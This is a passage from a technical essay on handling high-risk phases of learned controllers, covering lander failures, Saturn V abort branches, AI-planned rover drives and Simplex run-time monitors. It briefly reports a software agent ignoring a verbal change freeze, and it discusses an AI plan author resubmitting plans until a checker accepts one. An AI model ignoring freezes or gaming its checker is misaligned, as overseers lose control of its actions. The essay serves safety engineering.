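Entry and exit also need separate thresholds, or the controller will switch rapidly in and out of the fixed plan. Suppose the plan applies above a speed of 100, and the speed sensor has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the true speed stays at 100 and the sensor gives 100 independent readings a second, the controller will switch about 50 times a second. If the plan instead starts above 100 and ends below 94, a false exit at that speed requires a reading six standard deviations too low, which would happen about once in four months. However, the restriction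 will last a little longer than necessary.

The phase should also have a maximum duration, because drift builds up while the plan runs. In the earlier example with a = 1, disturbances of size 1 and a correction capacity of 15, a designer who accepts a 1% chance of exceeding the capacity can allow at most 33 steps. When the time runs out, the monitor should switch to the fallback controller and alert a person. It should not return authority to the learned controller, because elapsed time is no evidence that the danger has passed. A robot arm can stop and wait, but a lander burning its last fuel has no safe state to hold, so its designers have to prepare a degraded way to finish the landing.

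Someone must also be able to override the monitor. Where needless restriction does little harm, anyone can have permission to start the restriction, including the learned controller. Only a person, or a separate program whose information the learned controller cannot alter, should have permission to end it early. The override should take a single action, so that nobody can forget a second step, as the X-15-3's pilot apparently did.

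All this holds only if a false entry does little harm, which isn't always the case. When a lander drops its parachute, it ends one phase and begins another, and it can't reattach the parachute. An irreversible transition like this needs strong evidence even though it is also an entry.

### A learned controller that takes over at a preset time

A *tokamak* is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a neural network in a simulator to control the plasma in TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error according to a numerical reward.

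In each experiment, a conventional controller first formed the plasma and held its position and current. At a preset time, called the handover, the neural network took over and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. Neither controller followed a fixed plan, so the example is relevant only to marking the boundary.

In one test, the handover to the network came at 0.0872 seconds. The network stabilised the plasma current at 110 kiloamperes, raised it to 150, stretched the plasma vertically and moved it by 10 cm. It then returned the plasma to its condition at the handover and reduced the current for a safe shutdown. Over the main part of the run, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in current and 0.75 cm in shape, within the researchers' goals of 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm.

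A clock trigger suits this task because the researchers started every simulated training run from a plasma state at the handover time, which they had reconstructed from an earlier TCV experiment. They also varied properties such as the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance within ranges taken from experimental data. To train the network to control two separate plasmas at once, they changed the starting state to match.

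If the handover happens at a preset time, the learned controller may take over a plasma that has formed badly. A further safeguard would be to check at the handover whether the plasma's current and position are within the range covered in training, and to keep using the conventional controller if they aren't.

The handover also came at a relatively safe time, when the plasma was only slightly elongated. Degrave and colleagues report that stretching the plasma makes it more unstable vertically. At the greatest elongation they tested, the instability grew at 1.4 kHz, so an uncorrected error would grow by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.7 milliseconds, or roughly a thousandfold in 5 milliseconds. A brief gap between controllers would be far more dangerous in that state. Designers who can choose the boundary should put it where errors grow slowly.

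Researchers have since applied the approach to other machines. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) adapts it to DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, using a simulator that models the plasma's magnetic and kinetic behaviour together. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues published a demonstration of such control on DIII-D in 2026. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) covers the narrower task of controlling the plasma's height in a Chinese machine. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites further work on the Chinese tokamaks EAST and HL-3. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) addresses control with varying sets of sensors, which is relevant when some sensors fail.

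### Mars Polar Lander

The next three cases involve conventional software, but a monitor for a learned controller could fail in the same ways. NASA lost Mars Polar Lander during its descent on 3 December 1999. The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, concludes that the descent engines most probably shut down too early.

Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds and treated two consecutive positive readings from any one leg as a landing. To prevent an early shutdown, it was not supposed to use the sensor data until the radar measured an altitude of 40 metres.

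The legs unfolded about a minute before that point, while the lander was still hanging from its parachute. In ground tests, the jolt of unfolding usually produced a false touchdown signal that lasted, on average, 5 to 33 milliseconds. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always gave two positive readings, and the software stored the result.

At 40 metres, the software checked whether any sensor was stuck in the "on" position. The jolt was long over, so the sensors passed. The software then acted on the stored touchdown signal and would have shut down the engines while the lander was descending at 13 metres per second. It would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

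The software relied on an old signal without checking whether it was still present. Engineers corrected the code for a lander planned for 2001 with one line that cleared the stored result before each new test.

Clearing the old signal is a better fix than requiring two legs to agree or requiring several positive readings in a row. Requiring two legs to agree might have failed because the same jolt affected all of them. In the second of two realistic tests with the 2001 lander, JPL found that signals from two of the three legs lasted long enough to cause a shutdown. Requiring five positive readings in a row would have excluded any signal shorter than 40 milliseconds and added a delay of about 30 milliseconds after a real landing, but the next lander's legs might shake for longer.

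Engineers had several chances to find the fault. The rule against using early sensor data appeared in the system requirements but not in the software requirements, so nobody tested it. A full leg test in June 1998 might have exposed the problem, but the sensors had faulty wiring, and technicians did not repeat the test after fixing it. Engineers discovered the error only when one of them, testing the 2001 lander, pressed the touchdown button too soon, let go, and later saw the engines shut down early.

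The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board could not confirm this explanation. It is based on the tests and the code, which indicate that at least one leg almost certainly sent a false signal if the lander got that far.

### Schiaparelli

Schiaparelli's descent went as planned until the parachute opened and the lander began to swing. Its inertial unit, which measures rotation and acceleration, could not register turning that fast. The unit set a warning flag, and while the flag was on, the software calculated the lander's tilt as if it were turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. The calculated tilt was wrong by about 165 degrees, so the software treated the lander as almost upside down.

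The radar worked correctly when it came on. The software calculated the altitude by multiplying the measured distance by the cosine of the tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a distance of 4 km would become an altitude of about −3.9 km.

The software detected a conflict between the radar and the inertial unit, but after the check had failed for more than 5 seconds, it timed out and the software accepted the radar data anyway. The designers had reasoned that the lander could not land without radar. They had planned for a faulty radar but not for a faulty tilt estimate.

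Because the lander appeared to be below ground, the software released the parachute and fired the thrusters. It was programmed to shut them down when the lander's calculated energy, which combined speed and altitude, fell below a threshold. The large negative altitude met that condition at once, so the thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of the planned 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The lander then fell from about 3.7 km and hit the surface at roughly 150 metres per second.

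The software used its estimate of the tilt without checking whether the resulting altitude was possible. Tolker-Nielsen recommends rejecting negative altitudes and any drop from 3.7 km to below ground within a second. The radar echoes were also evidence against the tilt estimate, because an upside-down lander could not have received them from the surface. According to the report, the landing would probably have succeeded if the warning flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds, as the engineers expected. Nobody had measured its duration when the unit was delivered.

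Schiaparelli's time-out is a bad kind of override because it resolved the disagreement after 5 seconds without any new evidence about which source was wrong. Waiting indefinitely would also have destroyed the lander, so the time-out should have led to a different way of landing. Tolker-Nielsen suggests that the radar could have helped determine the tilt, which would have allowed a landing attempt in a degraded mode.

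### Hakuto-R Mission 1

On 26 April 2023, Japan time, ispace tried to land its Hakuto-R Mission 1 spacecraft on the Moon. As the spacecraft passed over a crater rim, where the ground drops about 3 km, its measured altitude rose sharply. *Moon Monday #129* (Mehta) notes that the reading was correct. But ispace (2023) found that the reading differed so much from the expected altitude that the software treated the sensor as faulty and ignored it from then on.

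The lander completed its planned braking and slowed to less than 1 metre per second, but it estimated its altitude as zero when it was still about 5 km up. At that speed, the remaining descent would have taken more than 80 minutes. The lander kept sinking slowly after its scheduled landing time until it ran out of fuel and fell.

Here the software relied on the expected altitude instead of a good measurement. It did not check whether the terrain could explain the jump, and it had no way to readmit a sensor whose later readings remained consistent. A maximum duration for the phase could have triggered a recheck of the sensor. If the estimated altitude is zero and the scheduled landing time has passed without contact, the estimate is suspect.

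Part of the cause was that ispace moved the landing site after the critical design review in February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. Engineers should therefore retest the triggers whenever the route or task changes, even if the code stays the same.

Neither always trusting the sensor nor always trusting the estimate would have been a safe rule for these landers. Schiaparelli's tilt estimate and Hakuto-R's expected altitude were both wrong, but the filter that rejected Hakuto-R's altitude reading was there because sensors do sometimes fail. When two sources disagree, at least one must be wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. The monitor needs a third source, such as a terrain map, or an action that is safe whichever of the two is right.

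### Phases that a program can test

In software, a high-risk phase often exists only as a message such as "no releases until Monday". A program cannot reliably check for a phase defined this way, and at least one software agent has ignored a freeze given to it in words. The program needs a stored value that it can read before each action and that the agent cannot change.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a tool of this kind called Change Calendar. AWS's *GetCalendarState* describes a command that returns OPEN when changes are allowed and CLOSED when they are not. If a program checks several calendars at once, the command returns OPEN only if all of them are open. AWS's *Adding Change Calendar dependencies to Automation runbooks* shows how to make an automated procedure stop unless the result is OPEN.

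AWS lets users choose whether a calendar is open or closed by default. If someone forgets to enter a freeze in an open-by-default calendar, changes go ahead during the dangerous period, whereas forgetting to enter a permitted period in a closed-by-default calendar only delays work. A delay usually does less harm, so closed by default is the better choice for systems where a wrong change could destroy data.

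A check before a step shows only whether changes are allowed at that moment. If a change takes 40 minutes and a freeze begins in 25, the check returns OPEN even though the change would run into the freeze. The AWS command can also return the time when the state will next switch, so a program can refuse to start work that it cannot finish by then.

A calendar can mark the start and end of a release freeze because people choose the dates. It works much less well for a database migration, which moves stored data or changes its structure, because the duration depends on the amount of data and on what goes wrong. The migration program should record its own progress, and the phase should end only when a separate check confirms the result.

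| | Release freeze | Database migration |
|---|---|---|
| Starts when | The scheduled time arrives, or an engineer starts it early | The migration program is about to make its first change |
| Ends when | The scheduled end has passed and the release manager has confirmed it | The program reports success and a separate program finds that the old and new data match |
| If the status is unreadable | Treat the freeze as in force | Treat the migration as in progress |
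| At the maximum duration | Ask the release manager to extend or end it | Pause at the next safe point and call an engineer |
| Who may end it early | The release manager | The engineer in charge, after checking the data |

The maximum duration needs care in software. Programs often protect shared data with a lock that expires after a set time, so that a crashed program does not block the others forever. If a migration crashes halfway and its lock expires, an agent that checks only the lock will conclude that the database is free to use. The lock can expire safely only if the record of the unfinished migration remains and the agent must check it too.

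## Writing and checking the plan

Once the monitor can detect when a high-risk phase begins and ends, engineers have to write a plan for what the system will do in between. The plan needs the commands, a variable that indexes them, the expected state at each point, a limit on deviation from that state, branches for foreseen faults, and an action to take when no branch applies.

### What the plan contains

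Boeing's 1967 equations for the Saturn V's tilt program calculated the pitch command from a series of polynomials in time, each covering one part of the climb. Boeing raised the polynomials from third to fourth degree to fit a path adjusted for the expected wind more closely. The yaw command was simple enough to check by eye. It was 1.25 degrees between 1 and 8.75 seconds, to clear the launch tower, and zero otherwise.

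The expected state gives the computer something to compare with its measurements. Boeing's *Saturn V Launch Vehicle Emergency Detection System Analysis, SA-504* (1968) describes a test for faulty accelerometers. Every second or so, the computer compared the velocity gained since the last test, ΔV, with the gain it expected from the acceleration it had last used, ΔVₑ. It accepted the measurement if

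0.5·ΔVₑ − m ≤ ΔV ≤ 1.5·ΔVₑ + m

where m is a fixed margin. If the measurement fell outside this range, the computer used stored values for the rocket's thrust and mass instead. The margin was 6 while the first stage burned. If that is in metres per second, an expected gain of 30 m/s would allow any reading from 9 to 51. Between stages, when the thrust changes abruptly, the margin rose to 50 on two of the three axes.

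The limit on the vehicle's own deviation should come from the correction capacity. In the earlier example with a = 1, each remaining step adds a random disturbance with standard deviation s. If C is the correction capacity and T the length of the phase, the chance of exceeding the capacity at the end stays below about 1% as long as the deviation at step t is less than

C − 2.33·s·√(T − t)

With C = 15, s = 1 and T = 25, the limit is 4.6 at step 5, 7.6 at step 15 and 12.7 at step 24. It is tightest early because more drift is still to come. A single limit for the whole phase would be too loose at the start or too strict at the end.

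A limit that is too strict can end a mission that would have survived. The Saturn V's emergency detection system aborted the flight automatically if the rocket turned too fast. Boeing's *Saturn V AS-507 Launch Vehicle Operational Abort and Malfunctioned Flight Analysis* (1969), which covers the rocket that launched Apollo 12, found that the limit of 4 degrees per second could cause a false abort if certain engines failed 75 to 80 seconds into the flight. Boeing raised the limit to 10 degrees per second for the period after 120 seconds.

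The same parts apply to software. The table compares the Saturn V's first stage with a possible plan for a database migration.

| Part of the plan | Saturn V first stage | Database migration |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Time since launch | Last step that a separate check confirmed |
| Commands | Pitch and yaw angles | The exact command for each step |
| Expected state | Velocity gained since the last test | Number of records after each step |
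| Tolerated deviation | A range around the expected gain, and a maximum turning rate | No missing records, and at most twice the rehearsed running time |
| Branch for a foreseen fault | Pause the tilt after an engine failure | Reconnect and check the last step before repeating it |
| Action if no branch applies | Abort, and pull the crew clear | Stop at a safe point and call an engineer |

### The branch for a failed engine

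If one of the Saturn V's five first-stage engines failed, the rocket climbed more slowly than the tilt program assumed. On the normal schedule it would have leaned over too early. The flight program therefore paused the tilt for a time f, which depended on when the engine failed. If χ₀(t) is the normal pitch command and the engine fails at time t₁, the new command is

- χ₀(t) until t₁
- χ₀(t₁) from t₁ to t₁ + f
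- χ₀(t − f) after that

According to Boeing's 1968 analysis, the computer also postponed the end of the tilt by f, the length of the freeze. A failure at 45 seconds causes a 13-second freeze, so the tilt ends at 166 seconds instead of 153. At 100 seconds, the rocket follows the command originally meant for 87 seconds.

Because this branch has only one input, the time of failure, engineers could simulate it across the whole first-stage flight. Boeing's 1969 analysis gives these results for the loss of one engine:

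| Time of failure | Result |
|---|---|
| Before 0.2 seconds | The rocket falls back onto the pad |
| 0.2 to 0.9 seconds | It hits the posts that held it down |
| Before 5.7 seconds, engine 1 or 2 | It hits the launch tower |
| Before 3.5 seconds, engine 4 | It clears the tower but later loses control in dense air |
| About 60 to 95 seconds | It remains controllable in September and October winds up to the 95th percentile |

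In the first three cases, the crew would have had no usable warning, and Boeing assumed they would die. The plan had no branch that could help them. Listing such gaps is still useful because it lets the people who approve the launch decide whether to accept them.

The engine 4 case shows the limits of a branch that only shifts the clock. After such an early failure, the air loads peaked between 110 and 130 seconds instead of at about 77, so the rocket met its most dangerous conditions after the control system's gain was due to drop at 105 seconds. Boeing attributes the loss of control to aerodynamic instability and a lack of control authority. Engineers who delay one part of a plan should check every part that still runs on the original clock.

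A scheduled change can also make a fault more dangerous. If an actuator pushed one engine to the end of its range between 100 and 107 seconds, the vehicle could lose control, partly because the change in gain jolted it. The same fault between 108 and 160 seconds did not cause a loss of control.

### When one branch disrupts another

The Saturn V also had a branch for the loss of two adjacent outer engines late in first-stage flight. From 134.8 seconds into the flight, the remaining engines would shut down automatically, because their uneven thrust could turn the rocket out of control. However, the second stage's start sequence could not begin until 152 seconds. After a shutdown at 134.8 seconds, the rocket would therefore coast for 21.6 seconds before the second stage reached 90% thrust, compared with 4.4 seconds in a normal flight. If the rocket was already turning when the coast began,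 the second stage might be unable to regain control.

The coast also made the accelerometer test reject correct readings. With no thrust, the accelerometers measured almost no gain in velocity, but the test was still set for a large one. The computer used its stored values instead, which led to an error in its calculated position. If the second of the two engines failed before 149 seconds, three such rejections would leave the rocket in an orbit that came dangerously close to Earth.

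Boeing suggested starting the second-stage sequence as soon as the first stage shut down. This would prevent most of the losses of control and give a safe orbit whenever the rocket stayed under control. The shutdown was a sensible response to the engine failures, but the designers had not adapted the timer and accelerometer test to it. Every branch of the plan therefore needs its own expected states and tolerances.

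### Checking the plan by simulation

A plan that works in the expected conditions may fail when the wind, thrust or mass differs. For the 1968 analysis, Boeing varied the control gains by 10% and the point where the air forces act by a fifth of the rocket's diameter, and misaligned the engines slightly. Its engineers also chose the worst timing for gusts. The worst gust arrived when the fault occurred if that was after 40 seconds, and near maximum dynamic pressure if the fault was earlier.

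Saturn V engineers commonly varied one quantity at a time, as Hanson and colleagues did in 1995. This saves computing time but can miss interactions between them. For example, suppose the load on a structure is proportional to the product of two errors, both zero in the expected case. Varying either error alone produces no load, so engineers using this method would not see that the two together could break the structure.

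Engineers now usually vary everything at once. In *Evolution and Impact of Saturn V on Space Launch System*, Ahmad, Anzalone and colleagues (2019) describe a typical check of the Space Launch System, which uses 2,000 simulated flights under randomly varied conditions. The simulations include a model of the flight software and up to 300 ways the structure can bend. A computer cluster can run all 2,000 flights in less than an hour. Ahmad and colleagues think the older method probably gave answers close to those of random sampling, but they consider random sampling more accurate.

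If none of 2,000 simulated flights fails, the failure rate is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence, by the same 3/n rule as before. This bound applies only to the simulated conditions. If the simulation omits a fault or its winds are too weak, more runs will not reveal the mistake.

Software engineers can rehearse a migration on a copy of the database. With 20 steps and five kinds of fault at each step, they can test each fault on its own in 100 runs. Testing every pair would take another 4,950 runs, so random sampling is a practical way to look for interactions here as well. They should also stop a rehearsal after every step to confirm that an engineer can continue or undo the migration from there.

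### Updating the plan just before use

A plan written months ahead must rely on average conditions. NASA adjusted the Saturn V's tilt program to the average wind for the launch month, or for the whole quarter in summer, when the winds changed little. On launch day, engineers simulated the flight with the measured winds to help decide whether to launch, but they did not change the tilt program.

This approach can keep a rocket on the ground even in mild weather. In 1988, NASA delayed the launch of the Space Shuttle Discovery because the winds were too light. NASA had prepared for autumn winds, but the winds that day were typical of summer, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Flight of the Shuttle Discovery*.

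NASA later began fitting the Shuttle's first-stage steering to the winds on launch day. *Space Shuttle Day of Launch Trajectory Design Operations* describes how weather balloons at the launch site measured the wind and atmosphere, and engineers in Houston adjusted the trajectory, then checked the vehicle's loads, control and performance. For the Space Launch System, Ahmad and colleagues describe a similar update a few hours before launch, using wind data mainly from radar, with balloons as a backup. A separate group at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center checks that the new trajectory stays within preset limits and that the measured winds are safe to fly through.

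United Space Alliance (2010), the contractor that ran Shuttle operations, said such updates could triple the chance of being able to launch. That is mainly a gain in availability, because without an update NASA could have waited for better weather.

When a task cannot wait, updating the plan is worthwhile only if the update removes more risk than it adds. In the earlier 25-step example, a steady push of 0.4 per step that the forecast missed raised the plan's risk from 0.27% to about 16%. An update that removes the push is worthwhile if its chance of introducing a fatal mistake is below about 1 in 6. If the missed push is only 0.1 per step, the old plan fails 0.64% of the time, and that chance has to be below about 1 in 270.

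A late change can introduce a mistake if the wind shifts after the balloon flight, someone loads the wrong file, or a corrected value conflicts with another part of the plan. Standard checks do not always catch a poor value. *STS 130 Non Optimal SSME Trim OMS Mass I Load Selection* (2009) concerns a preset number that the Shuttle's autopilot used to track the centre of gravity and trim the engines. The number passed the standard trajectory checks, but a separate Boeing review questioned it before final approval. This was not a launch-day change, so reviewers had time to look again, which they might not have had a few hours before launch.

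Engineers can reduce this risk by testing the update procedure in advance. The 2,000 simulated flights for the Space Launch System include the step that adjusts the steering to the day's wind, so they test many of the plans that the procedure could produce. On launch day, reviewers can then check one result of a familiar method instead of judging a new method under time pressure. Engineers should also keep the last approved plan and set a deadline after which nobody may change the plan. If the update fails its checks, they can postpone the phase, or use the old plan if it is still safe in the new conditions.

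### A learned system as the author of the plan

A learned system can also write a plan that something else carries out. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory tried this with NASA's Mars rover Perseverance in December 2025. A radio signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so human drivers cannot steer the rover live. They normally study the terrain, choose a series of waypoints and send them to the rover.

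Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, chose the waypoints for two of the Perseverance rover's drives. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that the model analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and then generated a continuous route. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, engineers had given Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. The model built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

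The engineers ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result, reports that the drivers made only minor changes. In one place, ground-level images that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers divided the route there more precisely. This suggests that reviewers should look at information the plan's author did not have, because reanalyzing the same data may repeat the same mistake.

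Perseverance's own navigation system can steer around obstacles between waypoints, so a closed loop ran underneath the fixed plan, as on the Saturn V. The learned model did not control the rover during the drive. If it had produced a route over a dangerous slope, the engineers could have rejected the route before the rover moved.

Two successful drives show that the method can work, but they are little evidence of how often it would fail. Even if the drives were independent and equally difficult, two successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78% at 95% confidence. The engineers estimate that using Claude would halve route-planning time. That saving is safe only if it comes from drafting the route and leaves enough time to check it.

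Checking becomes less reliable if the author can keep submitting plans until one passes. If a simulator wrongly accepts 1% of bad plans and its errors are independent, a model that submits 100 different bad plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. The final check should include test conditions that the author cannot see, and reviewers should know how many earlier versions failed. These precautions matter even more when a language-model agent writes a plan for its own later use, since the same misunderstanding could affect both the plan and its execution.

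### Rules for models that change between reviews

Regulators also have to decide how a product may change after approval, though over years instead of hours. In December 2022, the US Congress authorized the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each.

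FDA guidance finalized in December 2024 recommends that a plan for an AI-enabled device have three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain a model on images from a new type of scanner and release the new version only if it detects at least 95% of tumours in a separate test set.

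The guidance is not binding, but the ordinary rules still apply to changes outside an approved plan, and they require a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A plan can also include updates that software makes automatically, so FDA approval of a plan does not guarantee that the model stays frozen until a person reviews the next version.

European aviation guidance is stricter on this point. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper on machine learning that assists or works in a team with people. It covers only models that finish learning before approval. Developers should define the conditions in which the system may operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and verify that the model still works as intended on the aircraft's hardware. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications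 for consultation.

Both approaches fix the version of a model but not its actions, which still depend on its inputs. Suppose a model that sets drug doses makes no dangerous errors in 10,000 representative tests. It could still give a dangerous dose in as many as 3 of every 10,000 uses. Freezing the weights stops further training from changing that rate but does not make any particular dose safe. For an operation in which a wrong dose could kill the patient, a doctor could approve a dosing schedule in advance, with branches for foreseen complications, and not allow the model to depart from it.

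## Holding a physical controller to the plan

A reviewed plan offers no protection if the learned controller can still send its own commands to the motors, so another component has to block those commands. That component should be simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. *Run-time assurance* is the general term for mechanisms that check a controller's commands as the system runs and change the unsafe ones. The best-known design, the Simplex architecture pioneered by the computer scientist Lui Sha, lets an unproven controller run a real machine under supervision.

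### The Simplex architecture

A Simplex system has a learned controller, a fallback controller, a monitor and a switch. It repeats this cycle, often many times a second:

1. The sensors measure the system's state.
2. The learned controller proposes a command, and the fallback controller computes its own.
3. The monitor predicts the state the system would reach if it carried out the learned controller's command until the next cycle.
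4. If the fallback could still keep the system safe from that predicted state, the switch passes on the learned controller's command. Otherwise it passes on the fallback's.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between two sets of states. The *constraint set* contains every state that currently breaks no safety rule. The *safe set* contains only the states from which a given controller can keep obeying the rules indefinitely. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes could stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to test whether the next state is in the fallback's safe set.

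If the system starts in that set, it never leaves, because the fallback keeps it there by definition and the learned controller may act only when the next state is also in the set. This guarantee holds whatever the neural network outputs, so engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof. But the proof assumes that the monitor predicts correctly, that the switch acts in time and that the fallback performs as expected.

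Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance, or the monitor can simulate the fallback's actions during operation and check that they lead to a safe state, such as a stopped car or a circling aircraft. Simulation is often the only practical choice for complicated systems, though Hobbs and colleagues note that a longer simulated recovery is more sensitive to errors.

The proof does not depend on how the network works, so the design also appears in proposals for much larger models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes using large general-purpose models to help a machine perceive and plan, with a Simplex layer between the learned controller and the machine. The paper is a research agenda, so it is not evidence that the combination works.

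### A braking example

Suppose a car is travelling towards an obstacle at 15 m/s. The brakes act 0.3 seconds after the monitor decides to switch to the fallback, and the learned controller may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time. The fallback then brakes at 5 m/s².

During the delay the car covers 15 × 0.3 + ½ × 2 × 0.3² = 4.59 m and speeds up to 15.6 m/s. Braking from that speed takes another 15.6²/(2 × 5) = 24.34 m. The switch must therefore come at least 28.9 m from the obstacle. For a speed v, a delay τ, an acceleration a and a braking rate b, the minimum distance is

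vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/(2b)

A designer who forgot the delay would calculate 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 m. If the monitor switched at that distance, the car would hit the obstacle at about 8 m/s.

Now suppose the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 3 m/s². If the monitor still switches at 28.9 m, the car hits the obstacle at √(15.6² − 2 × 3 × 24.34), or about 9.9 m/s. The monitor, the switch and the fallback all work as intended, but the guarantee fails because it depends on the designers' model of the fallback, which overestimated the braking.

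Designers could always assume a wet road and switch at about 45 m. On a dry road, the learned controller would then lose authority 16 m earlier than necessary, which is about a second of driving. Designers could instead measure the road's grip and adjust the distance, but safety would then depend on that measurement too.

### Dangerous states and dangerous phases

The monitor in this example switches because the car's state is dangerous. A monitor can also switch because a high-risk phase has begun, even if every measurement looks normal. The first rule works only if the monitor can recognise the danger and predict how the system will respond. The second requires engineers to know where the danger lies and to have a plan ready. A system can use both:

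| | The next state is in the fallback's safe set | The next state is outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the high-risk phase | Learned controller has authority | Fallback takes over |
| During the phase | System follows the fixed plan | Fallback takes over, or the plan's abort branch begins |

Suppose the plan for passing a school crossing is to drive at a steady 5 m/s, whether or not the sensors detect anyone. With the same delay, the car can stop within 4 m on a dry road. If the road turns out to be wet, a car that starts its emergency stop 4 m from an obstacle hits it at about 3.2 m/s, with about a tenth of the energy of the 9.9 m/s collision, so the fixed plan makes the mistake about the brakes much less dangerous. However, the monitor has to start the phase at least 26.4 m before the crossing on a dry road to give the car room to slow down.

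The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters shows why designers have to check how the two rules interact. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it saved a student pilot who passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The monitor continuously simulates this one manoeuvre and starts it when the predicted path would hit the terrain. The human pilot plays the role of the learned controller in this example, since nobody can prove that a pilot will always act safely.

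Auto GCAS must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling. A landing aircraft is supposed to approach the ground, and a sudden pull-up next to a tanker could cause a collision. Designers have to switch off the fallback in these phases, even though it is safe in others. Designers who combine a fixed plan with a fallback should therefore check, for each phase, whether the fallback's manoeuvre is safe.

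### Checking the fallback during operation

Classical Simplex requires engineers to work out and prove the fallback's safe set, which is difficult for systems with complicated dynamics. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. The fallback can be a neural network and can make mistakes, because the monitor checks each of its plans before relying on it.

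At every step, the main controller proposes one command, and the fallback adds a sequence of commands that should bring the system to safety. The monitor simulates the whole sequence and accepts it only if the system never breaks a rule, even if the system repeats the last command forever. If the monitor accepts the sequence, the system carries out the first command and stores the rest. If the monitor rejects the sequence or runs out of time, the system carries out the next command from the last sequence that passed.

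The system therefore always has a checked plan available. Mehmood and colleagues prove that it stays safe if it starts with a safe plan and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one. They also prove that the main controller stays in control if a safe plan still exists after each of its commands, the fallback always finds one, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. The second proof matters because a monitor that rejected every plan would also keep the system safe, but would never let the main controller act.

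Tests of the design used simulated F-16s that started evenly spaced around a circle and flew towards its centre. The fallback used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system that researchers had analysed mostly for encounters between two aircraft. The monitor required a separation of 1,500 feet.

| Number of aircraft | Closest distance with the networks alone | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
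|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on much wider detours. Black-Box Simplex intervened only enough to keep them 1,500 feet apart.

The 15-aircraft result had a margin of just six inches. That was enough because the monitor checked its plans with the same aircraft model that the simulation used. Real aircraft differ from their models, so the required separation would have to allow for the difference. Computing time could also be a problem. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the system chose new commands every two seconds. If one processor simulated 15 aircraft in turn, it could simulate only about 7 seconds of flight for each in those two seconds. The aircraft would then have to keep following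 their stored plans, without new ones.

The stored sequence is a short fixed plan that the system would carry out open loop. When Mehmood and colleagues added errors to the measured positions and speeds of simulated robots, the range of places each robot might reach grew over the course of the sequence. Engineers could adapt this design to hold a system to one plan for a whole phase by making the monitor stop accepting new sequences when the phase begins. The last accepted sequence would have to cover the entire phase, and people would need time to review it.

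### Changing a command as little as possible

A filter can adjust an unsafe command to the closest safe one instead of replacing it. Hobbs and colleagues describe *active set invariance filters*, which solve a small optimisation problem in every cycle. If u* is the learned controller's command, the filter outputs the command u that minimises (u − u*)² while meeting a condition that keeps the system in its safe set.

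For the car, let h be the spare distance, meaning the distance to the obstacle minus the distance needed to stop. One possible condition is that h may shrink by no more than its own size per second. Leaving out the delay, with dry brakes and a speed v, this limits the acceleration to

u ≤ 5(h/v − 1)

At 15 m/s the car needs 22.5 m to stop. The filter then gives these limits:

| Distance to the obstacle | Spare distance h | Highest acceleration allowed |
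|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 22.5 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 37.5 m | 15 m | 0 |
| 30 m | 7.5 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 22.5 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

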